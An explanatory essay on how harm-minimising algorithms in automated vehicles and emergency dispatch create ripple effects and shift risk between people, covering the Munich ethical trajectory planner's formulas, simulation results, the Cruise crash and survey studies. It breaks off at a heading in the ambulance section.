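# Unintended consequences of harm-minimising algorithms: ripple effects and the limits of local optimisation

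## What a harm-minimising algorithm calculates and what it leaves out

A harm-minimising algorithm compares the actions available in the present situation and chooses the one with the lowest estimated harm. Automated cars use such algorithms to steer and brake, and software for dispatching ambulances, allocating donor organs and keeping aircraft apart uses the same approach. Even a correctly calculated choice can increase harm elsewhere, because the calculation includes only some of the action's effects.

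Suppose an automated car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road. A van is approaching in the other lane, and four more cars, each carrying one person, are catching up from behind. The automated car can follow at the cyclist's speed, cross the centre line to overtake, or squeeze past within its own lane.

### The planning loop

The trajectory planner is the software that picks the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022) published the design and code of one such planner, from the Technical University of Munich, in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. It generates many candidate paths from the car's current position and speed. A neural network predicts each other road user's most likely path and the spread of probability around it. For each candidate, the planner calculates the probability of a collision with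 each road user and multiplies it by an estimate of how badly the collision would injure people. It discards candidates above a maximum acceptable risk, as long as at least one candidate is below it. The planner then adds penalties for lost time and for discomfort, such as hard braking, to the risk of each remaining candidate, and the car follows the one with the lowest total. The cycle repeats at the next time step. In Geisslinger and colleagues' example of a car behind a cyclist, the overtaking path exceeds the maximum risk, so the car stays behind the cyclist.

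In the middle of that cycle, the planner calculates risk in the technical sense, which is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, gives the example of a nuclear reactor with a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, which comes to one expected death. The Munich planner rates severity from 0 (nobody hurt) to 1 (the greatest possible harm), estimating it from the two parties' masses and speeds and the angle and point of impact. It deliberately ignores age and gender. Other formulas determine how the planner distributes risk among road users. Most use probability multiplied by severity, but one considers only the greatest possible harm, however improbable.

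The cost function is the formula that turns each candidate into a single number. Since it adds injuries to minutes, it needs a common unit, and the choice of unit has a large effect on the result that is easy to overlook. Goodall cites the values that the United States Department of Transportation recommended in 2015, which were $9.4 million to prevent one death and $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time. At those rates, twenty seconds of one passenger's time are worth about seven cents, or roughly 8 billionths of a death.

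A small table can then show the cyclist scene. The unit is a billionth of a death, and the collision figures are illustrative, not measured. For example, a wide pass has a 2-in-100-million chance of hitting the cyclist, with a severity of 0.5. Multiplying the two gives 10 units of expected harm to the cyclist.

| Option | Risk to the cyclist | Risk to people in the van and the car | Passenger's delay | Total |
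|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| Pass wide | 10 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| Squeeze past | 100 | 5 | 0 | 105 |

The car waits while the van is approaching. Once the van has gone by, the wide pass scores only 10 and waiting still scores 12, so the car pulls out. It does so only because the planner counts delay. On injury alone, waiting scores 4 and passing scores 10, so a planner that minimised only harm would follow the cyclist all the way to the cyclist's destination.

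### What the sum leaves out

This is local optimisation, which means choosing the best action for one situation, one decision-maker and a short time ahead. The system-wide optimum is the set of decisions that gives the least total harm over everyone affected and the whole period considered. The two may well coincide on most stretches of road. Where they differ, the difference consists of ripple effects, which are changes in harm that the algorithm's chosen action causes outside the situation it evaluated. Some ripple effects are also externalities, the economists' word for a cost that falls on someone the decision-maker does not count. Others affect someone the algorithm did count, but at a later time than it considered.

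The calculation has four limits, and the most obvious is which people it counts and how much weight it gives each of them. The table leaves out the four drivers queueing behind the automated car, but including them does not obviously help. If each loses twenty seconds, together they add about 32 to the harm of waiting. That brings it to 44, against 30 for the wide pass, so the car now pulls out in front of the oncoming van. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, the philosopher Kauppinen warns against adding up small losses until they outweigh a serious one. He calls minimising total expected harm the simplest view, but argues that a driver should let a rockslide crush a thousand parked cars rather than run an equal risk of permanently damaging one cyclist's arm.

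Kauppinen's other objection concerns responsibility. Three students racing home jump over a wall into the path of a truck, and the only way to miss them is to steer onto a footpath where one man is walking back to work. An algorithm that minimises the number of people hit would steer the truck into the walker. Kauppinen holds that this would be wrong, because the students created the danger and the walker did nothing to cause it. Including people's harm in the calculation doesn't by itself protect them either. Goodall describes an automated car, driving between a large truck and a small car, that moves slightly towards the small car because a crash with it would be less severe overall. This reduces the total expected harm but exposes drivers of small cars to a little more risk, which they never agreed to.

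The calculation also leaves out what happens beyond the next few seconds. Half a minute up the road from the car behind the cyclist, there may be a blind bend where every way of passing is worse. Replanning only partly makes up for this, because the planner will account for the bend when the car gets there but cannot recover the gap in traffic it passed up earlier. Formal safety proofs also cover a short period. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) puts it at one or two seconds, during which the proof guarantees that the vehicle will not itself cause a collision. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, describe "butterfly effects", in which a seemingly innocent action leads much later to an accident that is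 the car's own fault. They argue that these effects make many otherwise reasonable rules for careful driving impossible to verify.

Many planners also treat other people's behaviour as fixed. For every candidate plan, they predict that the cyclist will ride straight on, although a rider with a car close behind may well edge into the gutter. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) distinguishes planners that extrapolate everyone's present motion from "interaction-aware" planners, which model how others will react to the robot's own plan. Interaction-aware planners are harder to build, and *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) notes that many models work from a single high-confidence prediction.

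*Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2024) describes a robot and a pedestrian who reach a doorway from opposite sides. The doorway is wide enough for both. A robot that predicts the pedestrian's path before planning its own assumes the pedestrian will walk straight through the middle, so it dodges unnecessarily, when a real pedestrian would probably have left some room. Planning both paths together does not fix this if the planner assumes that people are as willing to make room at the door as in the open. The robot then predicts that the pedestrian will rush the gap, and plans to rush it too. An example with one robot and one pedestrian can't show how often such errors happen, but it does show that they can make a robot too aggressive as well as too cautious. Tests can also leave out how people respond to the machine. Geisslinger and colleagues, for example, ran their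 planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios in which the other road users did not interact with the car.

Finally, the calculation leaves out other machines running the same rule. If the four cars behind the cyclist are also automated, all four wait, forming a slow line that nobody further back can pass in one go. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (2026) reports a small experiment in which two vehicles travelled as a pair under identical software. Under one rule, each vehicle predicted that its partner would take a contested gap, so both gave way. When the pair drove clockwise, stalls rose from none to 0.42 per run and the measure of progress fell from 0.87 to 0.81. Another rule, which made optimistic assumptions about the partner, had a small advantage (0.04 metres) in tests against recorded partners, but lost it when the partner ran the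 same rule. Tests against recordings cannot expose this conflict, because a recorded partner makes no assumptions of its own.

### Why zero risk is not available

A planner with a risk ceiling of zero would have nothing to choose from, because every row of the table contains some risk, including the row for staying behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. They give the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which has no absolutely safe action because nothing it does, including standing still, can prevent its neighbours from hitting it.

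Roboticists call the practical result the freezing robot problem. Sun and colleagues quote a 2010 definition, in which beyond a certain complexity the planner finds that "all forward paths are unsafe, and the robot freezes in place". They think this describes only the extreme case. They cite one study in which performance worsened threefold at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which robots stopped completely only at 0.55. They consider a car creeping across an intersection a milder form of the same problem.

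Extra caution can make a robot freeze. Planning for the worst that everyone else might do is a known cause of freezing in dense crowds, according to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. But overstating uncertainty can also make a robot less cautious. In the simulations of *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026), a planner froze when it overestimated the uncertainty in its predictions of pedestrians and underestimated the uncertainty in its own position. When both uncertainties were inflated, the probability of a collision spread so thinly over the map that it fell below the planner's threshold everywhere, and the robot drove aggressively.

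Regulators have therefore accepted some risk. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no *unreasonable* safety risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026).

*Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the standards body BSI, defines the term as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss. Typical reasons the vehicle cannot continue its trip are a breakdown, a failure of the automated system, or a departure from the conditions for which the maker designed it. Under UN guidance in the document archive GlobalAutoRegs, the vehicle may stop in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest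 parking spot. These outcomes are very different for the drivers behind the cyclist, since a car that stops in its lane sends all four of them out around it into the path of the van. "Minimal" therefore means less risky for this vehicle than carrying on, and nobody has to show that the stop is the least risky option for the street.

### Side effects, malfunctions and the Cruise crash

Here, a side effect is harm that arises while the software works as designed. In a malfunction, a sensor fails or a bug makes the program do something its designers never specified. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues draw a similar distinction between functional safety, which concerns such failures, and nominal safety, which concerns whether the system's decisions are safe when it runs without error. A third kind of case fits neither category neatly, because nothing breaks but the system applies its rule to an incorrect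 reading of the situation.

The best-documented case is the crash of a driverless taxi in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. A human driver in the next lane struck a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped, then drove towards the side of the road with her underneath. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, the software wrongly classified the crash as a lateral collision and made the car pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed still.

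Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. The safety engineer Koopman (2024) used their reports to reconstruct the timing in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. The car came to rest 1.78 seconds after the impact and was moving again at 1.83 seconds. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote assistance staff were connected within five seconds, but the manoeuvre was already under way. The car stopped early only because its software registered abnormal wheel slip; it never recognised the person underneath. Koopman advises reading both reports as the most favourable account Cruise could give.

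Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman classes the case under "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the system worked as designed but the design was inadequate for the situation. Clearing the lane after a side impact is a sensible rule, and Koopman suspects that public anger over stranded robotaxis blocking traffic had pushed the design towards it. The dragging harmed the person the software was supposed to be assessing, and a correct assessment would have prevented it, so it was not a ripple effect. Cruise could therefore recall 950 units of the software and state that with the update the car would have remained stationary. No such update exists for the car behind the cyclist, because that car has assessed the road correctly.

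Earlier in Koopman's timeline, 4.8 seconds before the impact, the Cruise car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the human-driven car were consistent with a collision between them. The software did not account for that possibility, and the car kept accelerating. This looks less like a misreading than an omission, since the software seems to have left a crash between two other road users out of its calculation until the pedestrian was in the Cruise car's lane.

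## How a vehicle's planner moves risk from one road user to another

A planner can also raise the risk to a person it has included in its calculations. When an automated car drives between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from the truck brings it closer to the cyclist. The car's position in its lane therefore divides the danger between the cyclist and the car's own passengers, whether or not anyone designed it to. Lowering one person's risk by raising another's is called risk shifting. The process is unusually easy to follow in the Munich planner, because Geisslinger and colleagues wrote the division of risk into their formulas and published them.

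### From a speed change to a number for harm

The planner looks two seconds ahead and replans from scratch ten times a second, according to Geisslinger's dissertation on the same software, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). For each candidate path and each nearby road user, it needs a probability of collision and an estimate of harm.

The planner calculates the probability of hitting a cyclist from the neural network's forecast of the cyclist's position. The forecast covers a range of possible positions, with those near the middle more likely than those at the edges. At each moment, the planner adds up the probabilities of the positions that the car would overlap. This sum does not account for errors in detecting the cyclist or locating the car. The forecast may also give some probability to places where no cyclist could ride, such as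 beyond the edge of the road, and Geisslinger notes that this makes the collision probability too low.

Harm depends on how abruptly a crash changes each party's speed. For a road user A in a collision with B, the planner first calculates how fast they are moving relative to each other:

$$v_{\text{rel}}=\sqrt{v_B^2+v_A^2-2v_Bv_A\cos\alpha}$$

where *v* stands for speed and α for the angle between the two directions of travel. It then shares the relative speed out by mass, *m*, so the lighter party takes the larger change:

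$$\Delta v_A=v_{\text{rel}}\cdot\frac{m_B}{m_A+m_B}$$

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car at 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist who is riding at 15 km/h and weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle. The collision raises the cyclist's speed by 33 km/h and lowers the car's by 2 km/h.

Another formula converts the speed change into the harm value:

$$H=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,c_0-c_1\Delta v-c_{\text{area}}}}$$

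Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to crash records from the US road-safety regulator, separately for people inside a vehicle and people outside one. The term *c*<sub>area</sub> accounts for which part of the vehicle is hit. *H* is the probability of a serious injury (level 3 or higher on the scale that crash researchers use). For the same change in speed, *H* is higher for a cyclist than for a car occupant. In the raw records, crashes on the driver's side also looked worse than those on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is more often occupied. The developers made the two sides equal so that the planner would have no reason to prefer hitting cars on the passenger's side.

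The planner multiplies the probability of a crash by its harm to get a risk for each moment of the two seconds, then keeps the highest value. It does not add the risks together, because a crash at 1.0 seconds and a crash at 1.1 seconds are mostly the same crash.

The planner then rejects paths that exceed the maximum acceptable risk. If every path exceeds it, the planner keeps them all and compares them on risk alone, ignoring comfort and lost time. In Geisslinger's simulations, however, lowering the maximum from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million raised total harm by about 6 per cent. He suspects that slowing or stopping can lead to crashes when the surrounding traffic does not react.

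### Four ways of counting the same risks

Among the paths that remain, the risk part of the cost function decides who carries the danger. With *n* road users in the scene, it reads

$$J_{\text{risk}}=w_BJ_B+w_EJ_E+w_MJ_M-\frac{w_B}{n}J_R$$

The *w*'s are weights that someone has to choose. The other symbols have these meanings:

- $J_B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$ is the average risk, so it is smallest when the total risk is smallest. The developers call it the Bayes principle.
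- $J_E$ is the equality term. The planner takes the difference in risk between every pair of road users and averages those differences.
- $J_M=(\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$ is the worst-off term. It counts only the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however improbable. The exponent γ brings its values into the same range as the others.
- $J_R=\sum_i r_iR_i$ is the responsibility term, where $r_i$ runs from 0 up to, but not including, 1. Because of the minus sign, the planner gives less weight to the risk of people who caused the danger.

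The 2022 preprint prints the last term as $-w_BJ_B$, which would cancel the first term and leave out responsibility. But the explanation beside it describes the responsibility term, and Geisslinger's dissertation prints the formula as above.

The dissertation also adds the division by *n*, which matters because $J_B$ is an average and $J_R$ is a sum. Without it, a person's risk enters these two terms with the weight $w_B(1/n-r_i)$. In a scene with five road users, anyone with a responsibility above 0.2 would then have a negative weight, and the two terms together would reward the planner for endangering that person. With the division, the weight is $w_B(1-r_i)/n$, which stays above zero.

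The planner assigns responsibility by working out the area each road user can reach without breaking traffic law. A cyclist who could only be hit outside that area, for instance after running a red light, bears responsibility for the collision. So does a driver who runs into the vehicle ahead. Motor vehicles also always carry a small amount of responsibility, in proportion to the danger their mass poses. The developers left the values of $r_i$ for later research.

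The planner uses several terms because any one of them alone can lead to an absurd choice. In Geisslinger's example for equality, either two people both suffer the greatest possible harm for certain, or one of them has a 10 per cent chance of a minor injury. A planner using only the equality term would choose the certain harm, because both people would then have the same risk. Using only the worst-off term, it can choose a certain harm of 0.6 over a 50 per cent chance of a harm of 1.0. If it minimises only total risk, it can put all the risk on one person to make the total slightly smaller.

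Geisslinger rejected other principles. Egoism and altruism both depend on knowing which car is one's own. That conflicts with the fairness test he borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose rules without knowing their own position. Random choice would sometimes make the car take a path that its own calculation rated worse, which would be hard to justify to an injured person. Requiring consent would mean asking every road user ten times a second, which is impossible. He thought it reasonable to give immediate risks more weight than later ones, but left this out because it would have complicated the calculation.

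To set the weights, Geisslinger asked 247 people nine either-or questions about small scenes with given probabilities and harms. Their answers produced weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for the worst-off. For 80.6 per cent of participants, some weighting of the three terms could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7 per cent for random answers. The participants volunteered online, and he does not regard them as representative.

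### Three positions in one lane

Invented figures can show how much these principles differ in an ordinary scene. A car with one occupant passes between a truck and a cyclist. Hitting the cyclist would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.6 and leave the occupant unhurt. Hitting the truck would cause the occupant a harm of 0.2 and leave the truck driver unhurt. All figures in the table are per 100,000 passes.

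| Car's position | Collisions with cyclist | Collisions with truck | Cyclist's risk | Occupant's risk | Total risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the truck | 1 | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Near the cyclist | 4 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.3 |

A selfish planner drives near the cyclist, where its occupant's risk is only 0.1. A planner that minimises total risk drives in the middle. One that equalises risk drives near the truck, although the total risk is higher there than in the middle. The worst-off term does not affect the choice of position, because the greatest possible harm is 0.6 in all three and only slowing down would reduce it.

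On a single pass, the total risk of serious injury differs by less than 1 in 100,000 between the best and worst positions, and nobody watching the car could tell which rule it followed. Over a million passes, the expected number of serious injuries is 25 near the cyclist, 16 in the middle and 17 near the truck. Moving from the selfish position near the cyclist to the middle prevents 12 injuries to cyclists and adds 3 to occupants. Moving from the middle to the truck's side prevents another 6 injuries to cyclists but adds 7 to occupants.

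The Munich formula mixes these rules, and its result can depend on which road users the planner counts. With the survey's weights for total risk and equality, the position near the truck scores 0.511 and the middle 0.520, so the car chooses the lower score and drives near the truck. If the planner also counts the truck driver, whose risk is zero in every position, the averages change and the scores become 0.388 and 0.379. The car then moves back to the middle, which doubles the cyclist's risk. Counting more people therefore does not necessarily protect the ones who need it, although the margins here are narrow and an extra road user will often make no difference.

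### Who gained and who lost in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in their 2,000 simulated scenarios. Some scenarios came from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. The ethical planner gave equal weight to all its principles except responsibility, which was left out because the simulated traffic did not interact with the car. The selfish planner minimised only its own car's risk, and the standard planner had no risk term.

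Most of the calculated risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group. Both planners with a risk term lowered the risk for everybody. Vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body to protect them, had clearly lower risks under the ethical planner than under the selfish one. The car's own risk was only slightly higher under the ethical planner. The developers conclude that the ethical planner moved risk from vulnerable road users to the car, and that the risk to vulnerable road users fell by more than the car's risk rose.

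The simulated crashes supported this less strongly. Total harm to everyone outside the car was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the developers attribute to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. A planner can evidently shift calculated risk a lot without shifting injuries as much.

Geisslinger's dissertation repeats the test with the survey's weights and adds planners that each use a single principle. It reports harm to vulnerable road users and to everyone outside the car. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives the harm to people in other vehicles, which the dissertation does not list separately.

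| Planner | Automated car | Vulnerable road users | Other vehicles | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst-off only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Ethical, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk term | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to vulnerable road users by 1.91, but raised it by 0.51 in its own car and by 1.07 in other vehicles. Two thirds of the added harm fell on people who had neither bought the automated car nor chosen to ride in it. The dissertation describes the change as a shift from vulnerable road users to the automated car, which is true but omits the larger increase in other vehicles. A few crashes could account for a difference of this size, so the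 split may well differ in another set of scenarios.

The equality planner protected vulnerable road users best, but total harm was more than a third higher than under the planner that minimised total risk. Minimising only the worst possible harm was barely better than ignoring risk. Comparisons between planners are more reliable than comparisons between groups of road users, because the automated car's figures include crashes into fixed objects and the edge of the road, which the other vehicles could not have because they followed prepared paths.

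### The helmet problem

The planner protects cyclists in these tests because it weights collisions by severity, and a cyclist's higher harm value makes the car keep its distance. The same weighting shifts risk onto people who protect themselves. In the helmet problem, a car passes between two motorcyclists, one with a helmet and one without. If a collision would cause a harm of 0.3 to the rider with the helmet and 0.7 to the other, the car passes closer to the rider with the helmet.

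In the middle of the gap, the car has a 2-in-100,000 chance of hitting each rider. The risk per 100,000 passes is 0.6 for the helmeted rider and 1.4 for the other, a total of 2.0. If the car moves towards the helmeted rider, the chances become 3 and 1 in 100,000, the risks become 0.9 and 0.7, and the total falls to 1.6. A planner that minimises total risk therefore moves closer to the helmeted rider, because a collision would be expected to harm that rider less.

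The helmet still helps its owner, whose risk without it would have been 1.4, but the planner's response shrinks the reduction in that risk from 0.8 to 0.5. The other rider receives the rest of the benefit. On these numbers, nobody has a reason to take off a helmet, but the reason to buy one is weaker. A fleet with the same rule would repeat the disadvantage against the same kind of person, as the legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu argues about shared crash rules.

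The equality term also favours moving towards the helmeted rider, because doing so narrows the difference between the two risks from 0.8 to 0.2. The responsibility term could counteract this if the law required helmets and the planner treated riding without one as a violation. In this example, the car would stay in the middle only if the unprotected rider's responsibility value were above 4/7.

The Munich planner doesn't treat motorcyclists differently according to whether they wear helmets, because its harm formula only distinguishes people inside a vehicle from people outside one. The formula does use mass, however. It gives the occupants of a heavy car a lower harm value than those of a light car in the same crash, because their speed changes less. The planner protects cyclists by passing closer to the better-protected party. Most people would probably accept this between a cyclist and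 a car but object to it between motorcyclists with and without helmets, a distinction that can't be made from severity alone. The likely reason is that a car puts other road users in more danger, whereas a helmet doesn't endanger anyone.

### Risk as the other driver would estimate it

All these calculations estimate the chance of a collision from the automated car's side. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that the other person's estimate can be quite different. An automated car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in may have an accurate view of that driver and calculate a low risk. The driver, who has not seen the car coming, faces a much less predictable situation.

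The planner calculates the risk of each possible collision twice, once using the car's uncertainty about where the other road user will go and once using that road user's presumed uncertainty about the car. An egoistic planner minimises the first result, an altruistic planner minimises the second, and a collective planner minimises their average. Models of how other people predict an automated car's movements barely exist yet, so the researchers set the other road users' uncertainty by hand to low, moderate or high.

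Tolksdorf and colleagues ran the planners through 683 simulated scenarios in which the other traffic did not react: 547 T-junctions, 71 merges and 65 scenarios from recordings of a US highway. Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the risk to its own car by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each other road user by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. Total risk was the same or lower with the collective planner at every level of uncertainty, which the percentages alone do not show because they have different baselines.

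The altruistic planner did worst overall. It exposed its own car to considerable risk, yet did not consistently reduce other people's risk much below the collective planner's level. At the T-junctions, with high uncertainty, it covered an average of 46 metres, against 52 for the egoistic planner, and ended up closer to the nearest vehicle, at 3.6 metres on average instead of 4.1. A planner that ignores the risk to its own car is evidently not safe for others, which makes sense when any collision it fails to avoid also involves somebody else.

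Considering other people's view did not always make the car more timid. In one merging scenario, the collective planner accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers could predict its path well, and slowed down to merge into a larger gap further back when they could not.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences in both severity and uncertainty between the two sides of a collision. The criticism seems too broad, because the Munich formula gives each party its own speed change and harm value, although it does not estimate how well the cyclist can predict the car. Their own planner assumes that the car's movements do not change the risk of a crash between two other road users, so it would not penalise a manoeuvre that makes one driver swerve into another. The study reports reductions in calculated risk, but not how many crashes or injuries the planner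 prevented.

### How people divide the risk

Carmakers have a commercial reason to favour passengers. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed people about unavoidable crashes. Participants approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people and wanted others to buy them, but for themselves they preferred a car that protected its passengers whatever the harm to others. If buyers act on that preference, competition would push manufacturers to protect passengers even when that means driving closer to a cyclist.

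Some designs may already include preferences of this kind. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) describes a Google patent for adjusting a car's position in its lane. The car could move away from a truck even if that brought it closer to a small car on the other side. The patent also covers keeping more distance from vulnerable road users, so the same technique could also protect them.

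Krügel and Uhl suspected that people might choose differently when a crash was merely possible. In December 2021, they showed 1,807 people in Germany a picture of a self-driving car between two other road users. Each participant saw one of 29 situations and could slide the car sideways in 99 steps. The chance of a collision was very small and was lowest in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved. A participant who cared only about avoiding collisions would therefore leave the car in the middle.

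On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the car with more passengers and towards the one with fewer. When the emptier car held one person, they moved it about two steps for each additional passenger in the fuller car. Participants who had to imagine themselves inside the self-driving car moved it 1.6 steps per additional passenger, which was not a statistically significant difference. They were thus accepting a slightly higher risk of their own death so that any crash would kill fewer people.

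A follow-up study tested whether participants had understood the trade-off. When 51 participants had to find the safest position for themselves, they placed the car at 49.5 on average, almost exactly in the middle. Another 57 chose between two pictures, and 50 picked the right one.

Between one cyclist and a car with one occupant, participants left the cyclist slightly more room, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.088). When more people sat in the other car, participants moved the self-driving car towards the cyclist, exposing the cyclist to more danger to protect the car's occupants. Every crash in the study was fatal, so a cyclist's greater vulnerability could not affect the choice, and the result does not show whether people support the severity weighting in the Munich planner.

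Krügel and Uhl compare the finding to a rescue from a burning building. Someone may run in to save a child if there is a chance of getting out, but not if death is certain. The explanation is plausible, though a participant who moves a yellow car on a screen risks nothing. Krügel and Uhl suggest repeating the experiment with money that participants lose in a crash. The sample was also more selective than its size suggests. In the preprint, Krügel and Uhl (2022) report that 4,104 people took part and that only 1,807 answered both control questions correctly. The survey company matched the sample to the German population by age, gender and state, but the sample represents people who could follow the task.

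Severity also matters to people in cruder dilemmas. In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which participants programmed a car to save either its driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, but their choice depended on how likely they thought each side was to be injured. This fits Krügel and Uhl's view that answers about certain death are a poor guide to ordinary driving.

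### Objections to the sum itself

Even a popular rule may treat someone unfairly. In *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars*, Hübner and White (2018) reject the argument that self-interested people who did not know their place in a future accident would agree to minimise total harm. They object that it ignores the difference between people involved in a dangerous situation and people who are not. Someone on the footpath has a claim to be left out of a crash on the road, even if more people are in danger there. Hübner and White would keep harm minimisation but add constraints that protect the uninvolved. Their objection also applies to Geisslinger's survey, which likewise relies on the idea of people choosing without knowing their position.

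The Munich planner's responsibility term is a partial reply. In Kauppinen's case of three students who jump in front of a truck, it helps protect the man on the footpath by reducing the weight of the students' risk. If the truck would cause equal harm to everyone it hit, the total-risk and responsibility terms together would spare him only if each student had a responsibility value above 2/3. With thirty students, the value would have to exceed 29/30. Because the value can never reach 1, a large enough group of reckless people will always outweigh one bystander. The term also makes no allowance for people who are involved in the situation but have done nothing wrong. It gives a cyclist riding properly in the lane no less weight than the man on the footpath.

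A risk ceiling looks more like the constraint that Hübner and White want, because the planner cannot exceed it to benefit others while a path below it exists. In an unavoidable crash, however, there may be no such path, and the planner then goes back to comparing sums. Geisslinger and colleagues answer that such dilemmas are an extreme case of risk management, and that a planner spends nearly all its time distributing small risks. They also point out that the software has little information about blame. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or fleeing for their life, and the sensors would record much the same movement in either case.

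According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, a published commentary made a different complaint about the planner, that some of its ethical principles have been taken out of context and directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. The three-position example shows that the principles do conflict. Geisslinger argues that this conflict justifies combining them, because each principle corrects the others' worst recommendations. He also found that the total-risk and equality terms were closely correlated across the 2,000 scenarios and that the principles often led to similar paths. In some scenarios, though, the preferred paths were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds.

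The objection about context applies most strongly to the worst-off term. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, such as its distribution of rights and income. If a planner applies it to the next two seconds of driving and ignores probability, the car will accept a likely serious injury to avoid a remote chance of a terrible one. The simulation results for that term alone support this. Survey participants still gave the term about a third of the weight, so they seem to have cared about the worst-off person more than the crash results would justify.

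Geisslinger and colleagues do not recommend particular weights or a ceiling. They want the public to agree on both, and expect that countries or even individual users may want different values. In the three-position example, minimising total risk seriously injures 12 cyclists and 4 car occupants per million passes, while favouring equality seriously injures 6 cyclists and 11 occupants.

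## Ambulance dispatch and organ allocation: how helping one patient can cost the next

The Munich planner divides risk among road users it has already detected, whereas an ambulance dispatch decision can harm someone who has not yet fallen ill. The usual rule is to send the nearest free ambulance. *Modeling IN out-of-hospital emergency medical services*, a research review, describes this rule as widespread among both ambulance services and researchers. Sending the nearest ambulance gives the patient on the phone the shortest wait, but the rule doesn't account for the part of the city left without an ambulance until that crew is free again.

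### Two ambulances, two calls

Suppose a town has one ambulance in a busy zone and another in a quiet zone. A call comes from a street 4 minutes from the busy-zone ambulance and 6 minutes from the quiet-zone one. While a crew is dealing with it, a second call comes with probability *q*, and 80 per cent of second calls come from the busy zone. An ambulance needs 5 minutes to reach a caller in its own zone. If that ambulance is out, the other zone's ambulance needs 15 minutes.

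If the dispatcher sends the nearest ambulance, a second caller waits 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 minutes on average. If the dispatcher sends the one from the quiet zone, a second caller waits 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 7 minutes. The expected totals for both patients are:

- nearest ambulance: 4 + 13*q*
- farther ambulance: 6 + 7*q*

Sending the farther ambulance makes the first patient wait 2 minutes longer but saves the second patient 6 minutes, if there is one. If *q* is the probability of a second patient, sending the farther ambulance reduces the expected total wait when 6*q* is more than 2, or *q* is above one third. At *q* = ½, the expected total is 10.5 minutes with the nearest ambulance and 9.5 with the farther one.

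This sum gives every minute equal weight. If a minute matters *w* times as much to the first patient as to the second, the farther ambulance is better only when 6*q* exceeds 2*w*. If *w* is 3 or more, no value of *q* is high enough. So the nearest ambulance is the right choice for a patient in cardiac arrest, unless the next call is likely to be about as serious.

The answer also changes if the service counts late arrivals instead of minutes. With a limit of 12 minutes, the first patient is on time either way. The second is late with probability 0.8*q* if the nearest ambulance has gone to the first, and 0.2*q* if the farther one has. Sending the farther ambulance is then better for any *q* above zero, so the first patient waits longer even when a second call is very unlikely.

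### Fifty years of looking one call ahead

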